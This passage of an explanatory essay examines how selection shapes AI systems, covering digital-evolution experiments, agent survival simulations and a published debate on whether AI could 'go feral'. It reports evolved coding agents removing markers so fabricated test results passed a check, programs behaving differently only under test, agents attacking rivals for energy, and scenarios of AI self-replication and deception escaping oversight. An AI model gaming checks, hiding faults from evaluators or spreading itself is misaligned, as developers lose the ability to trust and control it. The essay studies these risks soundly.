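One reader objected that comparing personas to parasites is like describing Christianity as a strange text that infects people and makes them put up large buildings, without mentioning that Christians believe it. Users who think they have met a conscious being in distress will naturally try to help. A second reader answered that personas claiming to be conscious will spread whether or not the claim is true. Both can be right, because selection among texts works through people's beliefs, much as selection among peacocks works through what peahens like. To predict which texts will spread, we have to know what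 moves people to repost them. *Persona Parasitology* proposes a stricter test of the comparison, using the study of parasites to make predictions about personas and then checking whether they come true.

The personas were also vulnerable to the developer's decisions. Lopez saw the activity decline noticeably in August 2025, which she attributes to the removal of GPT-4o. She worries, though, that later models will learn from records of the campaign to restore GPT-4o that winning users' sympathy can bring a model back.

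Social networks for AI agents, which appeared in 2026, could let seeds spread without a person to paste them. A text spreads only if each post leads to more than one new post on average. If each post reaches 1,000 people and one in 2,000 reposts it, each post leads to half a new post on average and the seed soon dies out. If each post reaches 1,000 agents and one in 500 reposts it, each post leads to two, and the tenth round adds about a thousand. Agents that treat whatever they read as an instruction would be especially likely to repost a seed. But whoever runs such a network can block a known text everywhere on it at once.

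### AI systems that design their successors

Hendrycks also expects AI systems to build other AI systems. They could design a successor, write its training data and decide how much computing power to give it. He imagines them altering their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, with the systems under the fewest constraints improving fastest and drifting furthest from what their makers intended.

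That speed is plausible for prompts and program code, but much less plausible for the weights of a large model, because training one takes weeks or months and a lot of expensive hardware. Someone has to pay for the training and can refuse to.

Harris's model, in which every program designs the next one, is an idealised version of this channel. In practice, AI systems share the selection with automatic tests or people. In evolutionary search, for example, a language model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic test determines which versions are kept. A company might let a model propose a training method, test the method in the same way, and have its staff approve the result. The more of these steps AI systems take over, the more the outcome depends on what those systems favour.

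An AI system can influence its successor unintentionally. If it writes the training data, it may pass on preferences that nobody can see in the text, and experiments on subliminal learning suggest this is most likely when the successor starts from the same original model. If it also grades the candidate successors, it may give higher scores to those that reason or write as it does. The successor would then inherit both the system's preferences and the traits they favour.

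A line of descent continues only if each successor in turn gets the job of designing the next. A model that excels at medicine but that nobody uses for AI research leaves no descendants through this channel. Selection therefore favours skill at AI research, along with anything else that leads people or other systems to hand over the next round of design. Those other traits could include honesty and careful work, if those in charge check for them, or a talent for passing the checks.

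### Traits that cross between lineages

The channels differ most in who does the choosing, as the table shows.

| Channel | What spreads | What varies | Who or what chooses | Traits that do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and customers | Running copies of a model | The models and versions on offer | Company staff, then customers | Usefulness, low cost, a pleasing manner, being hard to replace |
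| Open-weight models | Files of weights | Fine-tunes, quantized versions, merges | Anyone who downloads or alters a model | Being easy to run and adapt |
| Training text | Habits, including hidden ones | What different models write | People and models that collect and filter data | Writing a lot, and passing the filters |
| Reposted prompts and personas | Short texts | Wording and character | Users, moderators, and agents that read posts | Working on many models, moving readers to repost |
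| AI-designed successors | Designs, code and training data | Whatever the designing system changes | The designing system, automatic tests, company staff | Skill at AI research, appeal to the designing system |

A trait can also move from one channel to another, or from one family of models to an unrelated one. Similarly, bacteria can take up genes from other species, which is how antibiotic resistance can reach a species that never evolved it.

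Merging is the most literal way to combine models, since it puts their weights together. Laufer and colleagues liken it to sexual reproduction. They found it much rarer than other ways of making a new model, but expect that if it becomes common, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could end up in one connected family. Imitation transfers less at a time and needs no access to weights. Hendrycks notes that when short videos made TikTok successful, its competitors copied the format. AI companies can similarly copy a rival's popular features.

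A trait can outlive the model in which it first appeared. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but said that feedback from users who liked the model had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including improvements to their personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Part of what those users liked about GPT-4o thus reached many people who had never asked for it. Useful safety features could spread between companies in the same way, provided customers or regulators reward the companies that adopt them.

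## What have experiments with evolving programs shown?

Researchers can let small programs evolve inside a simulated computer, then change one condition and run the evolution again. Nobody can rerun the history of GPT-4o in this way to find out which of its traits kept people attached to it. Researchers have been doing these experiments for more than thirty years, and have recently begun to include language models.

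### Copying in a limited space

In 1990, the ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a simulated computer for programs that copy themselves. He wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions and did nothing but copy itself. According to the arts organisation Ars Electronica, the program calculated its own size and location in memory, then copied itself elsewhere one instruction at a time. Tierra divided processor time among the programs and deleted the oldest ones and those that made the most errors. Tierra also introduced copying errors, so the programs varied.

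Shorter programs soon appeared. The smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as its ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. Its shorter length alone would have made it about 3.6 times as fast, so its code must also have been more efficient. Like Spiegelman's RNA, it had lost the parts it didn't need for copying. Some larger programs appeared too, including one with more than 23,000 instructions, but they quickly died out.

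Other programs became shorter by relying on their neighbours. Ray (1995) explains that the ancestor used templates, short patterns that marked places in its code, to find parts of itself such as its copying procedure. A program could also run a neighbour's code if their templates matched. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the parasites that resulted, which had no copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Immune hosts evolved, and then parasites that got around the immunity. Hyper-parasites took the parasites' processor time to copy themselves.

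Ray had expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but a complex ecology appeared the first time it ran without crashing. None of these programs had objectives. They came to exploit one another because memory and processor time were limited and any program could run another's code.

Avida, a successor from 1993, gives programs extra processor time for performing logical operations on numbers, which lets them copy themselves sooner. Richard Lenski and his colleagues used it to study how complex abilities evolve. The hardest operation, checking whether two numbers are equal, evolved in about half of their populations and took between 17 and 43 instructions. Some lineages reached it through harmful mutations, two of which halved fitness. Selection for copying can therefore build abilities as well as remove them, although here the experimenters had chosen to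 reward those abilities with extra processor time.

### Hiding a trait from a test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study how programs cope with frequent mutations without letting them get faster at copying themselves. He had Avida pause whenever a mutation occurred, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady at first, but then began to rise, which confused him.

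The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main environment, which helped but did not solve the problem. Programs now performed the tasks that sped up their copying, but only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. It faced the test once, when the mutation arose, but its descendants gained from the extra speed in every later generation. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main population and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors.

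None of these programs was aware of being tested. Mutation produced some fast programs that were also fast in the test and some that were not, and Ofria's procedure deleted only the first kind.

Lehman and colleagues also collected many cases in which programs scored well on a measure without doing what its designer wanted. GenProg, for example, repairs faulty software by evolving new versions and favouring those that pass the most tests. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, programs scored higher when their output more closely matched files of correct answers. One program deleted the files, and from then on it and its rivals all got perfect scores.

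### Copying that nobody wrote

Ray and the makers of Avida started with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. A byte is a unit of memory that can hold any of 256 values, and only ten of those values were instructions in their main programming language. In each round, the computer joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and then separated the two halves. A program could overwrite its own code or its partner's, and no score decided which strings survived.

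In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. They were probably not there from the start, because they took over in only 3 of 1,000 runs that stopped after 128 rounds, compared with 22% of such short runs when the researchers planted a handwritten replicator. Most lone replicators therefore fail to spread, much as a single new mutant often leaves no descendants. Replicators arose about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation. The researchers concluded that replicators came mostly from programs rewriting themselves and one another.

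Some of the same team have since revised this conclusion. The original study could detect replicators only once they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a single replicator. When programs interacted, the first replicator appeared after an average of 5 million programs. Generating completely random strings took an average of 29 million, but this fell to 450,000 when about half of the bytes in each string were instructions, and to 94,000 with one further adjustment. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, though random generation needed fewer programs only once the researchers knew which ingredients to favour. Interaction does seem necessary for replicators to spread. When the researchers blocked some of the ways programs combined copied pieces of code, replicators still appeared but did not take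 over.

How easily copying arises also depends on the language. In one language, a single byte could copy itself, and replicators took over in almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, another language, the shortest replicator the researchers could write had 60 bytes, and in a variant of SUBLEQ it had 25. No replicator arose in either, even after billions of executions, although planted ones often took over quickly. The chance of a particular byte turning up at random is 1 in 256, compared with about 1 in 10⁶⁰ for a particular sequence of 25 bytes. Even if a great many different sequences could copy themselves, one would still be too unlikely to turn up by chance.

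### Copying and usefulness together

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, rewarded random programs for doing something besides copying. They filled 32 separate grids with 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each, in the instruction set of a real processor, the Z80. Each grid had its own formula for programs to calculate, such as x² + 3. A program that gave the right answer for three inputs was much more likely to get a turn to interact with another program than one that failed, which had a 30% chance. Even with a turn, a program could spread only if it had code that copied it over its partner.

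Copying and problem-solving evolved together over a million rounds. The first successful replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, which left no room for anything else. As they spread, the number of tasks solved fell, because they overwrote programs that could calculate but could not copy themselves. Later, a replicator that needed only a few bytes to copy itself took over, and the number of tasks solved rose. The compact replicators also survived mutation better, so they took over even when the researchers removed the tasks, though more slowly.

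A program's usefulness thus protected it only once it could also copy itself. Usefulness can matter far more where people do the copying, since they can copy the programs that work. When Cicala and colleagues built copying into the system, the programs solved more of the hard tasks because they could use all 32 bytes for calculation. On this evidence, someone who wants capable programs has no reason to let them copy themselves.

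The researchers also gave successful programs fewer turns if they took longer to calculate their answers. Programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer, and in a minority of runs, some stopped early only during the test. The simulator stored the task's input in one part of the processor, where it was nonzero in 15 cases out of 16, but set that value to zero when programs interacted. These programs checked the value and stopped early if it was nonzero. This only saved time and did no harm, but as in Avida, selection had produced programs that behaved differently inside and outside a test, based on a detail that the experimenters had not meant as a signal.

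Progress depended heavily on how the grids were connected. When the researchers devoted the whole population to one task at a time, it solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks. Populations did much better when programs chose 5% of their partners from anywhere in the system, because solutions to easy tasks could then become the starting point for harder ones. With no mixing, the separate grids solved only the simplest kind of formula, and too much mixing made harder formulas less likely to evolve.

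### Language models that write the changes

Most random changes to a program break it. A language model can read a program and propose a sensible change, which greatly speeds up the search for better programs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used this method to evolve coding agents.

The experiment began with one simple agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, a fixed procedure picked a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studied records of its own test performance, proposed an improvement and wrote a new version of its code. If the new agent could still edit software, it joined the archive. Only the agents' code evolved, because the language model stayed the same throughout.

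On SWE-bench, a test that uses real faults in published software, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the evolved agents edited files more precisely and made several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. The improvements carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. A trait in an agent's code can therefore persist after the model it evolved with is replaced.

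The researchers then tried to evolve agents that would not make up results. When the model had a long record of earlier work to read, it sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that the software had passed, without running anything. To catch this, the researchers had the system insert markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If a marker turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a result. One agent reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications because it had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the model could still make up results without the check detecting them.

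A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format, so the model may not have been trying to defeat the check, but selection would have rewarded the change either way. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that agents gamed the measure more often when they could see that code.

An agent in this experiment would have gained nothing from wanting to copy itself, because it could not alter the procedure that chose parents. Later systems have changed how selection works and what agents can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole branches of the family tree rather than of single agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for modifying agents can itself be modified.

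In those systems an agent faces a fixed set of tests. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) instead had programs evolve against one another in Core War, a 1984 game. The programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to crash the others and be the last one running. Warriors that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote without evolution beat 1.7% of human-written ones on average. The researchers then had the model evolve a specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors. Between them, the specialists beat 89.1% of the human warriors, but the average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9%.

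The researchers next made each new warrior compete with all the earlier champions from the same run. Over successive rounds, the warriors got better against human-written opponents they had never faced. Warriors from 96 separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. This tendency was weak, but it suggests that competition may favour certain behaviour regardless of where evolution starts.

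In Core War, the competing programs, called warriors, tended to score best, averaged over all the runs, when they ran many processes at once. This is probably because an opponent has to stop every process to eliminate a warrior. The score rewarded only surviving and outlasting others. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a reasoning agent would make copies of itself to protect its goals. Here selection favoured something similar in programs that did no reasoning, though the language model that wrote them may have known the strategy.

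### Agents that can reproduce, share or attack

A different kind of experiment uses language models as agents in a simulated world. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid with patches of energy. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 150 to reproduce, and it died if it ran out. Agents could give one another energy or kill one another to take it.

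When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. To test behavior under scarcity, the researchers put two agents together with 20 units of energy each and no way to get more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The two Claude models and all three other OpenAI models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

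Masumori and Ikegami regard this as evidence of survival instincts, which they think models absorb from human writing. But they told the agents that they could reproduce, would die without energy, and could kill others to get it. In the example prompt they published, "reproduce" was one of six actions available at each step, and the agent's status listed its parent and descendants. An agent with no interest in offspring might well have chosen to reproduce sometimes. The researchers did try milder words than "kill" and got similar behaviour, but attacking was still one of the agents' options.

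Telling the agents in one added sentence that they were players in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the attacks without this sentence may reflect a real instinct. The change could equally mean that the model was playing whatever role the prompt seemed to call for. The evidence is also weak, because the percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. GPT-4o therefore probably went from five attacks to one. If the added sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

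In another test, the researchers told agents to collect treasure. When the route was safe, GPT-4o always complied. When the route crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly, it complied in only a third of trials, as did three other models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead, but they got only about half as far as on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them. If so, the agents that held back may have lost little, since an agent that died on the way couldn't collect the treasure.

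These simulations included reproduction but hardly any evolution. Offspring ran on the same model and standing instructions as their parents, so selection had little inherited variation to act on. The results show how particular models behave in a world described in terms of survival. To find out whether selection would make such behaviour more common, researchers would have to let agents inherit different dispositions and track the population for many generations.

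### From simulated worlds to deployed AI

Programs can copy themselves easily in most of these worlds. Tierra gave its programs memory and processor time, and in the soups of random programs each one could write directly over its partner. An AI model with 10 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 20 gigabytes, more than 600 million times as much as a 32-byte program, and needs expensive hardware, which usually belongs to someone who can switch it off. Tests on real computers are needed to show how far AI agents can get past such obstacles.

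A copying routine can't arise by chance in a large AI system as it did in a soup of short strings, but a language model has already learned how to copy a file. Deployed AI also wouldn't need millions of rounds to change, because a language model can rewrite an agent's code in a single step. The small experiments therefore exaggerate how easily AI systems could spread, but may underestimate how quickly they could change.

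Evolution in these worlds also tends to stall. In one study that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers let programs evolve their own mutation rates, and selection drove the rates to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so this helped in the short run but prevented further adaptation. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, evolved small neural networks to balance a pole on a cart. A network died if its pole fell, and could copy itself only into an empty neighbouring cell. After about 300 networks had lived, one evolved that never dropped its pole. Its descendants soon filled all 32 cells, and replication stopped because none of them died to free up a cell.

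Deployed AI is less likely to stall in this way, because people keep supplying new models, tasks and hardware. They can also intervene more easily. A company can change a chatbot whose personas spread like parasites, whereas host programs in Tierra could resist parasites only after a useful mutation.

The finding that carries over best to AI development is that selection favored programs that passed a test without having the quality it was meant to measure. This happened with random mutation in Avida and with changes written by a language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so it does not depend on tiny programs or free copying. It requires only that the systems vary, that people keep the ones that pass, and that some can pass without that quality. AI developers choose between versions of a model partly by testing them. If a developer rejects every version that shows a certain fault in testing,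 the remaining versions will include any whose fault appears only in use.

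## If people choose which systems survive, does natural selection still apply?

Lewontin's three conditions can hold whether breeders or wolves determine which animals leave offspring. In this minimal sense, natural selection still applies when people choose which AI systems survive, but there is dispute over what follows from that.

Hendrycks expects selection to make AI systems selfish, as it has made most animals. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that his argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, which selective breeding also meets. But the evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from the wild, where nobody chooses the survivors. Hendrycks had set this difference aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the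 difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it greatly affects which traits selection favours.

### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich treat being Darwinian as a matter of degree. They take the idea from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. One is the accuracy of copying, which has to be high but not perfect, because perfect copying would produce nothing new. Another is specialisation for reproduction, as in a hen, whose eggs can have descendants but whose wings cannot. A third is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning whether small changes to a genome usually have small effects on fitness. A fourth is how far an individual's success depends on its own features rather than its circumstances.

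For technology, it also matters whether traits cross from one lineage to another and whether intelligent agents direct the process, either by designing new variants or by choosing which ones survive.

| Dimension | Dogs | Most computer viruses | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional mutations | Almost perfect | Almost perfect for weights, loose for habits learned from another model's text |
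| Source of new variants | Mutation and the shuffling of genes | None, unless a programmer writes a new version | Further training and redesign, sometimes in large leaps |
| Effect of a small change | Usually small | Often breaks the program | Usually small, if the change is to the weights |
| Specialised reproductive part | Eggs and sperm | None | The weights, as distinct from what an instance picks up in a session |
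| Traits crossing between lineages | Rare | Only when programmers reuse code | Common |
| What decides which variants multiply | Breeders | The virus's success at infecting computers | Companies and users |

Computer viruses reproduce without anyone's permission, but most never vary, so selection cannot act on them. Dogs vary and inherit traits much as wolves do, but breeders decide which dogs mate. Language models differ from wild animals in most of these respects. OpenAI's staff developed GPT-5 and decided when to release it; it did not arise from GPT-4 through mutation and competition in the wild.

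Some of these differences have no bearing on selfishness. Large leaps and borrowing between lineages make AI evolution less like that of deer, but either could introduce a selfish trait as easily as a helpful one. Boudry and Friederich base their conclusion mainly on the last row of the table, the choice of survivors, which they too consider the most important difference. They judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems count as domesticated so far, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

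### What breeders select for

Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. We know that breeders chose floppy ears in cocker spaniels because they wanted cute dogs. In the technical sense of "selfish", it is also true that the spaniel's genes manipulate people into making more copies of them by giving the dog floppy ears, but we can't infer from this how a spaniel behaves.

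The outcome depends on what the breeders want, though. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich would call such systems domesticated, since people would control their reproduction. They warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe".

An AI system that understood how people were choosing which systems to keep might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with a reason to pretend must already be selfish, so pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that for deception to evolve by Darwinian selection, it would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

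The first reply does not account for selection producing concealment without a motive to conceal. This happened with the Avida programs, which copied themselves slowly only during Ofria's test. The second reply fits that case better, since Ofria noticed the problem and eventually fixed it. But he could measure copying speed directly, while AI developers have no direct measure of honesty.

Competition can also produce dangerous products that nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies competed. Passengers care about crashes, and an airline that neglects security may not survive. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy.

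Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators will find it harder to list the ways it could fail. Developers also don't understand how their models work inside. For most of history, breeders didn't understand the inner workings of their plants and animals either, and potato varieties sometimes turned out poisonous. Boudry and Friederich see no reason why either difficulty should favour selfishness in particular.

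However, passengers and regulators can see a crash. A market may protect people much less from a fault that its prices don't reflect. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with populations of 20 agents. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each received. In each of 25 rounds, they had to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. Wrong answers cost 500 units in one market and nothing in the other, where agents instead paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, using a language model to write variations on the prompts of the most profitable survivors.

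The agents began by writing about 310 tokens per problem. In the market that charged for tokens, this lost them about 210 units a round, enough to bankrupt a typical agent in its fifth round. By the end, average use in that market had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy from 37% to 10%, because a model that writes out less of its working makes more mistakes. In the market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%. When the researchers instead removed agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, though that change may have been due to chance, so rewriting prompts cannot explain the fall in accuracy in the market that charged for tokens.

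None of the agents knew the payment rules or how well it had done, so none could have been trying to cheat. People had set the rules, and a trait nobody was selecting for still changed drastically. But the agents became careless rather than selfish, and anyone who checked the answers could have changed the rule.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* about what they call evolvable AI. Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment without anyone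 setting the criteria. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* equates the first with domestication and the second with animals that "go feral", escaping and breeding without human control.

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several of the paper's examples of breeding, including EvoPrompt, which evolves better prompts, and AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. Tierra is the paper's example of an ecosystem, though its programs could not leave their simulated computer.

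The three authors think some current methods are edging closer to the ecosystem scenario, especially the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its search is open-ended and its agents also get better at writing improved agents. Boudry replies, correctly for that system, that people chose the coding tests that largely determined which agents had offspring.

The authors are more worried that breeding itself could produce systems that no longer need a breeder. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, explains that evolvable AI could inherit traits its parents had acquired and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Suppose developers breed agents for skill with computers until some can find new machines and run copies of themselves there. Selection among the copies would then favour whichever spread best, whatever the developers wanted.

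None of this requires human-level intelligence, since viruses spread and evolve without any intelligence. Boudry shares this part of the authors' view, and *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a shorter version of his argument, agrees that the debate about AI risk is too preoccupied with human-level intelligence. But the authors go much further than Boudry, and Szathmáry has warned of a new "major transition" in which AI replaces or dominates humans. The term comes from his work on rare reorganisations of life, such as the origin of many-celled organisms.

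### Is domestication a false comfort?

The *PNAS* paper argues against the comparison with domestic animals. Farmers select cattle for traits like the taste of their milk, which don't affect whether the farmer can control the cow. Developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which the paper describes as "closing the very gap that enables human control". The NESS (2026), a science blog, adds that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

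Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which have far surpassed the best grandmasters without becoming harder to control. He argues that a desire to dominate doesn't come with intelligence, so someone has to program it or blind selection has to build it over thousands of generations. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent good at finding security flaws could use that skill against the people trying to contain it. Even if Boudry is right about where motives come from, a system that got a harmful goal from training or an instruction would become harder to stop as its skills grew.

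Open-weight models raise a different problem, because no single breeder controls them. The *PNAS* paper says this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but social platforms may then select for engagement and criminals for skill at attack. Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties through thousands of uncoordinated decisions, often without intending to. He thinks AI systems are less likely to all evolve in the same direction when many selectors have different preferences.

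That is a good reply to the claim that one selfish type will take over everywhere, but a weaker argument that humans are in control. Darwin distinguished deliberate breeding from "unconscious selection", in which people favour some animals without aiming to change the breed. People who repost a chatbot's plea not to be forgotten are selecting unconsciously in this sense. They do all the copying, even though nobody has decided that chatbots should make such pleas.

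In July 2026, *PNAS* published a condensed version of Boudry's essay as a letter, "Domesticated, not feral", with a response from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. The letter accepted that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but called their view of how near it is "overstated". *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answered that breeding can go wrong even while people stay in control, because as systems become more complex, developers can judge them only by their "phenotype" (their observable behaviour) and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

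Suppose a model fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If customers then give it a million tasks, it will fail about 100 times.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that such evaluation carries some risk but points out that breeders judged dogs by their observable traits for millennia without knowing anything about genes. But a dog with a hidden fault can do only limited damage, while a company may run a faulty model on thousands of machines at once.

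The two sides disagree more about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training, and that systems could use this leverage to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry thinks that today's models only appear to deceive, because they continue whatever story the prompt sets up. A moth whose wings mimic something else leaves more offspring if the mimicry works, but he sees no such feedback for a released language model, because its spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He adds that when developers catch a model deceiving people, they train the next one not to.

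Boudry's point about feedback is plausible for a single conversation with a customer, but less so for tests before release, because a version whose faults go undetected in those tests is more likely to spread.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. The April paper had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had undergone selection in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been under domestication. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew how such viruses reach humans and could have restricted those routes in advance. As evidence that the threat is near, they cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, though they concede that this ability is not yet a product of evolution.

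They also invoke the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that precaution can also cause harm. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

Boudry and the authors disagree less than this exchange suggests. He finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He also agrees with the authors that, as with antibiotics, any imperfect attempt to wipe out such systems would favour the ones best at evading it. He expects a long arms race like the one already under way against computer viruses, whereas the authors fear the collapse of human society.

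Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but too vague for regulation. To judge whether a system can "become a lineage", they would check five properties: whether it can create new instances, whether its prompts or memories persist and pass to later versions, whether it has ways of varying them, whether anything selects among the variants, and whether it has access to the outside world. A system could have all five to some degree while people still decided how much computing power each variant got.

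### Harris's tree of programs

In Harris's model, AI systems design their successors, but people decide how much each design may multiply. He pictures every possible program as a point on an endless tree, with branches leading from each program to the successors it might design. Evolution only moves outward along the branches. Returning to an earlier program is practically impossible, since the number of different programs that would fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

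Two quantities drive the model. Q(n, m) is the probability that program m designs program n as its successor. It depends on how m works, and people can't set it. They do set f(m), the fitness of m, which is the computing power they allocate to its descendants. In each generation:

amount of n = sum over all m of Q(n, m) × f(m) × amount of m in the previous generation

Average fitness can fall indefinitely in this model. Suppose the first program has fitness 2 and designs a successor with fitness 1, which designs one with fitness 0.5, and so on. Each generation contains only one kind of program, so people have nothing better to choose.

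When there are alternatives, a program's own fitness may be a poor guide to which line will win. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 but all its descendants have fitness 2. If we start with 100 of each, A's line has 300 programs after one generation and B's has 100. After three generations, A's line still has 300, but B's has grown to 400. After ten, B's line has 51,200 programs and A's has 300.

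Harris measures this long-run success by the lineage exponent, g, which is the average factor by which a program's line multiplies per generation in the long run. If Z(s) is the number of descendants that one program has after s generations, g is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s grows. For B, Z(10) is 512, and the tenth root of 512 is 1.87. This value approaches 2 as s grows. For A, Z(10) is 3, and the tenth root of 3 is 1.12. This value approaches 1, so A's early advantage has no effect on its g.

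The lineage exponent never rises along a branch, because a descendant's growth is part of its ancestor's growth. If all the exponents exist (some lines fluctuate too much to have one), any branch whose exponent falls below the first program's will shrink towards zero as a share of the population.

### Locked copies

Fitness is certain to rise to its maximum under a condition Harris calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies.

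We can add locked copies to the declining line. We start with 1,000 unlocked programs of fitness 2. Of each unlocked program's successors, 10% are locked copies and 90% are redesigned programs with half its fitness. The first generation has 200 locked copies of fitness 2 and 1,800 redesigned programs of fitness 1, so average fitness falls from 2 to 1.1. In the second generation it falls to 0.81. But the line of the first 200 locked copies doubles every generation, reaching 1,600 by the fourth, in a population of about 2,000. By then average fitness has recovered to 1.7, and it keeps rising towards 2.

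Harris proves that this always happens if there is a ceiling, f*, on the fitness that programs can reach. If f* is 2, for example, some locked line will have a fitness above 1.9 and will keep multiplying by more than 1.9 forever. Unlocked programs might be just as fit, but they lose at least 10% of their successors to locked lines, so the number that stay unlocked can multiply by at most 1.8. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less also grow more slowly, so the locked lines above 1.9 take over. The same argument works for any level closer to the ceiling, such as 1.99 or 1.999.

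Under a weaker condition, where each program has a 10% chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, Harris can guarantee only that the population's long-run growth factor is at least 10% of f*, which is 0.2 here. If fitness has no ceiling, programs of very low fitness can repeatedly make up much of the population, even with locking.

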